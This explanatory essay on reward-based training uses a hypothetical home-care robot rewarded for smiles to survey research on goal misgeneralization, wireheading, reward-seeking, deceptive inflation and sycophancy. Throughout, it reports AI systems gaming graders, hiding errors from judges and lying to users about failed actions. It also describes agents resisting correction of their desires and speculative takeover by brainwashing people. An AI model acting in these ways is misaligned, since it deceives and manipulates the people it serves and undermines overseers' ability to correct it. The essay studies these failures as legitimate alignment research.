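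On this view, goal misgeneralization happens when an agent's desires fail to update, and specification gaming happens when they do update but the updates make things worse. The robot that threw out its client's letters could have both problems. Repeated corrections would weaken its desire for tidy rooms but also move its desires closer to what the smile detector rewards.

Byrnes gives a counterexample from his own life. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Smoking might produce a reward that would make him want to smoke again, but he never smokes, so that reward never changes his desires. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he uses people who avoid addictive drugs as an example of goal misgeneralization. Refusing the drug is sensible from the person's point of view,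 but a programmer who wrote the reward function would see an agent refusing to do what the function rewards.

A home-care robot that valued its client's wellbeing might refuse to flatter her for the same reason. This would protect it only partly, because it would still come to value smiles during ordinary visits. Unlike Byrnes, who can avoid cigarettes, the robot can't avoid polite smiles without avoiding its client.

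The agent could interfere with its own learning more directly, for instance by lowering its learning rate. Byrnes notes that software is much easier to modify than a brain. He also expects advanced agents to protect their desires by default, like a man leading a long disarmament project who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. He doesn't consider this resistance inevitable, because people often welcome gradual changes in their values.

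Such resistance could preserve a good desire or prevent engineers from correcting a bad one. Which desires an agent protects would depend on what it had learned by then, which would depend in turn on its training environment and perhaps even on the random numbers used to start training.

### Coins, keys and walls

Researchers can test what an agent pursues by separating things that always occurred together in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

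An agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.5%. The difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

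For the home-care robot, the coin corresponds to the smile, which the reward directly depends on, and the end of the level corresponds to something that usually accompanies smiles, such as a tidy room. The experiment supports Turner's view that an agent can collect a reward many times without coming to pursue the thing that triggers it. But it gives little reason to expect that more varied training alone would make the robot care about wellbeing. If clients smiled in untidy rooms too, the robot would learn to pursue smiles, because they would still be followed by reward.

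Another of the researchers' games shows how an agent can come to pursue a means for its own sake. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A home-care robot could come to value conversation in the same way, even if its reward rule gave no bonus for talking.

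The CoinRun agent also had separate parts for estimating value and choosing actions, and these had learned different things. Its value estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence did not clearly affect them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent run through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, moving away from the place with the highest value estimate.

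| Part of the system | What it responded to |
|---|---|
| Reward function | The coin |
| Value function | The wall at the end of the level |
| Action-choosing part | The direction "right" |

An agent that uses a separate component to choose its actions might behave badly even if its value function had come to favor wellbeing. The home-care robot's actions could not diverge from its values in this way, because it carries out whichever plan its value function scores highest.

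These results don't contradict Byrnes, because the agents were no longer learning from reward when the researchers tested them. Further training would have corrected them each time they missed a coin. The agents were also fairly simple game-playing networks, so the results are weak evidence about how an agent with foresight would treat its own desires.

### Smiling faces labeled "SAD"

A learner might also notice that its training was ambiguous and ask what its designers meant. Aligned AI built the HappyFaces image set to test part of this ability and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and all the other faces have "SAD". A program that recognizes expressions and a program that reads words would fit the labels equally well. Aligned AI warned that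 an ordinary classifier might follow the words because they are more prominent.

The program also receives unlabeled images, some of which show a smiling face marked "SAD" or an unsmiling one marked "HAPPY". It has to use them to learn to sort the images both by word and by expression, and a person can then choose the intended method. A program that sorted by word in both tasks would average 75%, because it would be right every time on the words and half the time on the expressions. Only a higher score shows that a program has separated the word from the expression. Aligned AI's best method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabeled images were mismatched.

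The result shows that a learner can use a modest number of unlabeled exceptions to separate smiles from another cue that otherwise always accompanied them. Wellbeing would be much harder to separate from smiles, because the image shows the smile and the word but not how the person's life is going. Also, the program only classifies images, so its score doesn't show which concept an agent would pursue.

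### Rats that approach the lever

Two animals can both learn that a cue predicts a reward, but only one may come to want the cue itself. Flagel, Clark and colleagues, in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied rats that learned this kind of prediction. In experiments of this kind, a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds, and then food arrives in a tray elsewhere. The rat gets the food whatever it does. Some rats (called sign-trackers) still approach and press the lever, while others (called goal-trackers) go to the tray and wait.

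Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever and drops of sugar water. By the end of training, the rats reached the tray within ten seconds of the lever's withdrawal on 97% of trials, with no significant difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers. So all the rats had learned when to collect the sugar, but the lever itself attracted the sign-trackers more strongly. Earlier studies had found that sign-trackers, unlike goal-trackers, will work to make the lever appear when no food follows.

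Morrison and colleagues then made half the rats ill after they drank sugar water in their home cages, so they learned to avoid it. When the lever next appeared, these rats went to the tray less than before, but their interest in the lever increased. Nearly all the effects of the treatment came from the goal-trackers. The sign-trackers' behavior apparently did not depend on whether they still wanted the sugar.

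This is consistent with Byrnes's account. The rats had not experienced the lever together with the unpleasant sugar, so no reward had yet corrected the lever's stored value. The test had only 20 trials and no sugar, so it can't show whether the attraction would survive long retraining. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* cites other evidence that sign-trackers are slower to change their behavior when the food stops or loses its value, but notes that a more recent study disputes this.

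The brain recordings are harder to fit into a simple theory. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error that drives learning. If so, the bursts should move during training from the food to the cue that predicts it. Flagel and colleagues found this shift in rats that learned to approach the lever, but not in rats that learned to approach the tray. Drugs that blocked dopamine also prevented rats from learning to approach the lever, but rats could still learn to approach the tray. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* concludes that dopamine is more closely tied to making a cue attractive than to making it predictive.

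If smiles become rewarding in infancy because they accompany food and comfort, a smile could work like the lever. Some people might then crave smiles, while others treat them mainly as information. But the lever is not a social cue, and nobody knows whether the same rats would differ in how they react to other rats. The comparison also fails for the home-care robot, because its reward depends on the smile itself. Its equivalent of the lever would be more like a laugh from the next room that usually comes just before a smile.

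### When language models pursue the grader's approval

Language models are usually trained on text about rewards before they receive any. One participant in the 2022 exchange argued that such a model would not have to discover the reward button by accident. Another objected that people know about their brains' reward centers without caring mainly about them. The first then said this knowledge could become a motive if the model recognized the task from stories about AI, predicted that the AI in such a story would press the button, and did the same. The reward would then strengthen whatever had led to that action.

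Newer experiments examine whether training has this effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that only repeats actions that earned high scores is not reward-seeking in this sense.

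The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

gap = R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single)

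Here R is the share of programs that mostly used single quotation marks. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 1, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −1. The documents had to describe the grader and users as having conflicting preferences because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions followed the grader more strongly. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

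In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
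|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Testing only under that condition would have made the extra training look beneficial.

Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency to favor the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models that learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which changing the model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

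These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves only habits tied to particular situations. The late o3 model changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed habit of breaking promises would not explain. But Turner's emphasis on situations may still be partly right. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model might follow simple rules for pleasing users in conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

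The evidence on reward-seeking during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. It also doesn't show why the model wanted the grader's approval. A model might value approval for its own sake, or use it to avoid changes to some other goal. Asking the model may not settle this, because *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to such questions with long speculation about what its examiners want it to think, and this reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

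A grader's approval, like a smile, can occur without the result the designers want. The programming experiments therefore make it more plausible that a capable agent would learn to predict what its judge will like. They don't show that an agent trained on faces would learn this, or that it would seek the smile rather than the reward that follows.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

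*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why models might come to think about reward. Its simplified model treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or based on a skill specific to that task. When an attempt succeeds, the approach it used becomes more common, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

Suppose that success on one task strengthens reward-seeking by 1 unit on that task and by 0.02 units on every other task. With a single task, each round of training strengthens it by 1 unit. With 1,001 tasks, the total for each task is:

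1 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 21

A skill that works on only one task gets no such help from the others. In the model, a greater variety of tasks can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first. The relationship between its starting probability and the number of tasks needed for it to become dominant is nearly a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

This assumes that reward-seeking gives the agent an advantage, either because it works better at first or because it improves faster, and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The author calls some of the model's simplifications unrealistic, including the strict division into two kinds of attempt, and proposes testing the model through experiments with language models. The o3 results fit the general prediction that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they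 don't isolate the effect of variety.

If the model is right, an assistant trained on thousands of tasks has more to gain from a general concept of reward than a robot trained with only one client, because predicting what the judge will like can help with every task. The robot would gain little from the concept, since a few habits will get it most of the available smiles.

An agent can be dangerous without thinking about reward, however. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a powerful agent whose reward depended on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent might seize control of the reward signal, but it might also leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise forever. Similarly, a robot that cared only about smiles could ignore its reward signal and still have a reason to force its client to smile.

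## Getting the signal by changing the person

A robot that forces its client to smile is wireheading another person. The term covers any case in which an agent manipulates someone, drugs her or alters her brain to produce the pleasure or approval that triggers its own reward. In ordinary wireheading, the home-care robot would rewrite its reward code or send a false signal down the wire. When it wireheads its client, it can leave the detector, the code and the wire as the designers installed them. The detector registers a real smile, and the client may really feel pleasure.

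*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) analyzes an agent whose reward comes from a person with a remote control. The agent is supposed to earn reward by improving the world, but its actions can also affect the signal, the person or what she observes. A robot with its reward button on its head could press it by banging its head against a wall. Securing the button doesn't solve the problem. In one scenario, the remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and the signal is encrypted, so the robot takes her vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever she gives it less than the maximum reward. Any history of maximum rewards is optimal for an agent that maximizes this reward, however the agent obtained it.

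Everitt and Hutter also describe a defense against ordinary wireheading, in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans to rewrite that function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting it, because the current function gives no reward for the higher numbers a new one would produce. But a home-care robot with this design would still give a high score to drugging its client, because the drugged client would smile and the current function rewards smiles.

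### From flattery to replacement

Flattery is the mildest way to change the person. It affects the client's mood and perhaps her opinion of the robot. She can still discount it, but the experiments on empty praise suggest she may not do so fully.

A robot that controls what she sees changes her evidence but not her standards. For example, it might empty the pill box before she notices the missed dose. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that slips stories about its achievements into its supervisor's news feed, or uses subtle cues to give him false memories of its good deeds. They also cite a real agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand where a human judge would think it was holding the object.

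An agent can also change what a person likes, perhaps without telling her anything false. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables does. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling satisfied and endorsing what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

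Drugs and surgery bypass a person's judgment altogether. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two well-known examples in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent smiles without giving them any pleasure, and one with the goal of making them happy might produce pleasure by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. Everitt and Hutter add a gentler case, in which an agent can't tell real smiles from fake ones and persuades its supervisor that he would look more attractive with a smile painted on his face.

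Finally, the agent can replace the person with something that gives the signal more efficiently, since people need food and sleep and get bored. For a smile detector, the replacement might be Yudkowsky's tiny smiling faces. For a mechanism that responds only to real pleasure, the replacement would have to feel pleasure. Yudkowsky also imagined a future in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the universe runs down.

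More intrusive methods are not necessarily more likely. An agent that can only talk will flatter, because it has no other option. A more powerful agent would weigh the effort and risk of each method against its reward.

### When the robot reads pleasure perfectly

Suppose engineers replace the smile detector with a meter that perfectly measures the client's pleasure on a scale from 0 to 10. An ordinary day with the robot's help averages 6, and a day on a drip of a euphoric drug averages 10. Even if she fights the drip for a whole day and her pleasure falls to 0, the robot's daily scores total 3,640 over a year, compared with 2,190 without the drip. Her refusal lowers the total only because she feels bad while refusing, and the robot could avoid that by starting the drip while she slept.

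In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes finds a weaker form of this motive in people. He thinks sympathy gives us some reason to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes, though the desire for approval usually outweighs that motive. He mentions lobotomies as a historical example. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he thinks a very powerful AI with only a pleasure reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure.

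In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick argued that we would have reason not to plug in for life, because we want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it.

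Nozick's argument applies to the error Hibbard admitted, in which a machine alters people to make them easier to satisfy. A client who wanted friends and music wanted more than the satisfaction they would bring. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure makes a life go well, could answer that people refuse Nozick's machine because they are attached to the lives they already have. But people can at least choose whether to enter that machine. A robot with a pleasure meter would plug them in whatever they decided, so even someone who would gladly enter the machine might object to the robot.

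### When the agent wants approval

An approval reward would penalize the robot for forcing the drip on the client, because she would think badly of a robot that did so. The robot could avoid this penalty by respecting her wishes or by changing what she thinks.

Byrnes imagines asking a powerful AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If its goal is for people to be pleased with the answer soon, it will try to write a convincing plan, which may not be a correct one. Specialists disagree about such plans, so some of them must already believe in plans that wouldn't work. If its goal is for people to be pleased in the long run, Byrnes expects it to have a reason to take over the world and brainwash everyone. It might even alter people's brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human can now.

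The two rewards therefore lead to different disasters. An agent rewarded for people's pleasure has an incentive to make them blissful even if they don't approve of it, while an agent rewarded for approval has an incentive to make people admire it, whether or not it has earned their admiration. Waiting for people's considered verdict does not help if the agent can influence that verdict in the meantime.

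Byrnes is unsure whether an approval reward has to end this way, and he argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue. The pessimist says that people stay honest partly because they can picture getting caught, a risk that a much more powerful AI could rule out. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues for their own sake. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash.

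### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learns from people's choices between pairs of its attempts at a task. The people see only some of what the agent did and have to guess the rest, so training favors whatever looks best to them.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers on a computer and then tries to install a second program, which works half the time. The human judge reads only the log. The assistant can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so a hidden failure looks the same to the judge as not trying. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing the second program earns 10. A visible failure loses 5 points, and a hidden failure loses 6.

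The result depends on how suspicious the judge is when the log doesn't mention the second program. The table gives the average score of each plan, first as it really is and then as it looks to a judge who thinks a hidden failure is 50% or 90% likely:

| Plan after installing the drivers | True score | Apparent score, 50% suspicion | Apparent score, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the second program and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
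| Try it and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

With the less suspicious judge, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The switch comes at a suspicion of 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations, the assistant changed its behavior at this predicted threshold.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means raising the apparent score by making the judge overestimate the agent's work more than she otherwise would. They also identify a less obvious failure, overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to stop the judge from underestimating it. In their example, a PhD student with an hour a week with an adviser could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour describing last week's work in detail. Similarly, a home-care robot might spend the afternoon explaining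 how it sorted the pills when its client would rather play cards.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the plan that looks best is not the best plan. The central step is short. For any plan, on average:

apparent score = true score + overestimation − underestimation

If a plan looks better than the best one but is actually worse, the last two terms together must be larger for that plan, so the judge must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

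A learning method could in principle correct for what the judge cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested one in four simulated cases where standard training had failed. It found the best plan in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the case with 50% suspicion, the assistant still hid the errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the judge's choices can't show how she values the two kinds of success separately, however many comparisons of this kind she makes.

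Using the corrected method also requires knowing how each judge infers what she can't see, which would be very hard to work out for real people. But a judge who knew the assistant's exact strategy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled even by an empty log.

### When the agent can change what people want

Lang and colleagues assume that the judge's values stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead model a person as having several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function.

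One of their examples is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he would score each showing at −100 and each step where the system does nothing at +10. A single showing turns him into a believer, who scores further showings at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If the showings stop, he returns to his original views and scores.

Over two steps, the system gets −100 + 100 = 0 for showing him conspiracy theories and 10 + 10 = 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it gets 100 for showing them and only 30 for doing nothing, so converting Bob becomes worthwhile. Over ten steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

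| Who scores all ten steps | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that counts Bob's clicks as they happen is closest to the second row, and one that asks for his verdict afterward is closest to the third. Both have an incentive to convert him. The home-care robot also belongs in the second row, because its reward depends on how its client reacts at the time.

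Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it can fail too. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one and convert him again if he ever recovered. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is miserable.

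The scores alone can't show which version of a person should count. Carroll and colleagues give Bob's exact scores to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once energized she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who would side with the original Bob would side with the later Diana, but a general formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

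A shorter planning horizon gives only partial protection. A system that plans two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but one that plans a single step ahead may favor clickbait for the immediate click, because its horizon is too short to include the later loss of the user's trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find faults in all of them. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person it could create would prefer the result to doing nothing. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, this rule requires the system to do nothing. It could also stop the home-care robot from coaxing a reluctant client through exercises she would later be glad she had done.

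These examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows what each version of the person wants. They prove that each approach can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people.

### Keeping a person almost well

An agent can also gain by preventing a change that the person needs. Marklund and colleagues show how this can happen when a reward function gives some credit for a step toward a goal as well as for the goal itself.

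In their example, an agent usually waits in a common state that has a reward of 0. On each step it has a small chance of moving to an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay indefinitely, or go on to the goal, which has a large reward, and then return to the common state.

Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step and the goal is worth 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designers value the intermediate state for what it leads to, and mistakenly give it a reward of 5:

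full round: (100 + 5) / 102 ≈ 1.03 per step

staying in the intermediate state: 5 per step

The agent stays there forever. By the designers' true standard, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Yet the reward function was wrong about only one state, by 6 points, and still gave 100 points for the goal.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI's reward function gives credit for each short success, the AI can keep earning reward by asking for one minute at a time. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. A home-care robot that earned reward whenever it cheered up a sad client would have a similar reason to let her become sad again.

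The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and the intermediate step is easy to repeat. They add that a provider would probably notice and fix the therapist's behavior, though the AI might then settle on a different intermediate step.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect a new generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They suggest basing these agents' rewards on measurements from the world, chosen to suit each user's goal. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network might calculate the reward from her heart rate, sleep and steps. If she wants to learn Spanish, it might use her exam results.

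The user would also report how satisfied she was. The agent would pursue the measurements, while a second process would use her feedback to adjust how the network combines them, with the aim of raising her satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning and correct any misalignment along the way.

Both men have since started organizations to build agents that learn from experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce an investment in Silver's new laboratory, which plans to build a system that discovers all its knowledge for itself. Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton cofounded to build agents that never stop learning.

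On a podcast, Silver discussed the thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He suggested that a system with the overall goal of supporting human wellbeing could pick up people's signals of distress and happiness, and would change what it was optimizing as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

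Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the system could get more reward by forcing people to give fewer distress signals, or by modifying them so that they do. It could also game the physical measurements, raising a user's step count by attaching her tracker to a paint shaker, or her hours of sleep by drugging her. Byrnes compared the rewards available to the second level to a snake pit, where choosing cleverly doesn't help because every option is bad. He admitted that the proposal is vague and that he may have misunderstood the two-level design.

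Sutton replied on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AIs are actually threatening or whether people project the threat onto them because they are unfamiliar, and pointed out that these AIs don't exist yet. Byrnes objects that Silver and Sutton's own paper makes detailed predictions about such AIs, so it should be possible to reason about the AIs' motives in the same way.

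Silver's suggestion could work well while an agent is weak. If the home-care robot's exercises hurt the client, her distress would lower its reward or lead the second level to change the measurements. Byrnes accepts that engineers can keep correcting agents this way for some time, but he expects the method to fail once an agent can foresee the corrections and plan around them.

How soon that happens depends partly on whether the agent can predict later adjustments to its reward, which the proposal doesn't specify. An agent that pursued only the current measurements would have no direct reason to influence the client's satisfaction. But if it could predict that her complaints would change its reward, it would have a reason to prevent them. It could do that by making the exercises less painful, or by giving her a sedative.

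## What training on human approval has done to language models

Companies have already trained the language models behind chatbots on human approval at a large scale. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Engineers then train it on examples of good answers and finally reward it for answers that people like. A chatbot can win approval by praising people, agreeing with them and leaving out bad news, and researchers have measured how often chatbots do this.

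### How ratings become a reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid raters read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the preference model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and in the most common version the scores turn into predictions like this:

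P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on his poem. Answer A praises the poem, and answer B explains why the second verse doesn't work. If A scores one point more than B, the preference model predicts that a rater would choose A 73% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers to a large number of requests, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the method is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Compared with the home-care robot's praise detector, it has a learned judge where the robot has a sensor:

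endorsement → rater's choice → preference model's score → reward

Companies usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each reward shapes how the trained model behaves.

The preference model acts as a built-in reward during training, because the chatbot neither learns it nor controls it. But unlike the approval reward that Byrnes attributes to people, it normally stops when training ends. A person can get approval reward from an admiring look at any age, and each look can change what she wants next. When a user thanks a chatbot, the chatbot gets no reward and its network stays the same, although the company may save the user's rating and train a later version on it. A chatbot that flatters its users is therefore acting on earlier training, and if the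 flattery turns out badly, nothing corrects it until engineers train the model again.

The reward also often comes from someone outside the conversation. A rater who reads an exchange about a stranger's poem has no pride in the poem. Unlike the home-care robot, a chatbot doesn't usually choose its answers by comparing predicted results. Training directly changes the probabilities of its words, which makes it harder to work out what, if anything, it wants.

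### Raters who chose the flattering answer

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had released by 2023. They asked each one to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. The comments were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

Users could also sway the assistants easily. When the researchers answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", an early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants sometimes went along with an error even when they could give the right answer. In one test, the researchers first checked that each assistant could identify who wrote 15 famous poems. They then asked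 it to analyze the same poems under the wrong poet's name, and the assistants frequently repeated the mistake without correcting it.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model used these labels to predict the raters' choices, and was right on 71.3% of the comparisons left out of its training. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful answers.

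The raters had only a mild preference for agreement. A second experiment tested how a preference model scores flattery that is also persuasive. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and produced three kinds of reply to a user who believed one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing defense of the mistake. They used a preference model to pick each defense from 4,096 attempts. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the defense above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the defense, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the defense higher 45% of the time.

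Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and their mistakes resemble those of the judge in Lang and colleagues' example, who saw only the installation log. The mistakes can't come from pleasure at hearing their own views confirmed, because the raters were not the users who held the false beliefs.

Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to slant its feedback toward the user's taste and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat mistakes or to adopt a user's wrong answer. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the model had probably learned part of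 it from human writing and the example answers.

A team at Meta has since looked at the raters again. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. They used an automated grader to judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The table shows how the answer that people preferred compared with the one they rejected:

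| Source of the ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that resisted the claim. The gap therefore depends heavily on who rates the answers and what instructions they are given.

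A model could learn to agree with users even from accurate ratings. If most users in the training data are right, agreeing with them and telling the truth usually earn the same reward, as smiles and wellbeing did for the robot whose client smiled exactly when she was well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from such data that agreement in general is rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong.

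### Models that picked out the users they could sway

Instead of paying raters, a company can train a model on feedback from its own users, which costs nothing to collect and reflects what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

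| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
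| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The model could find better-rated answers only through random variation in what it wrote, and its safety training worked against most of these behaviors.

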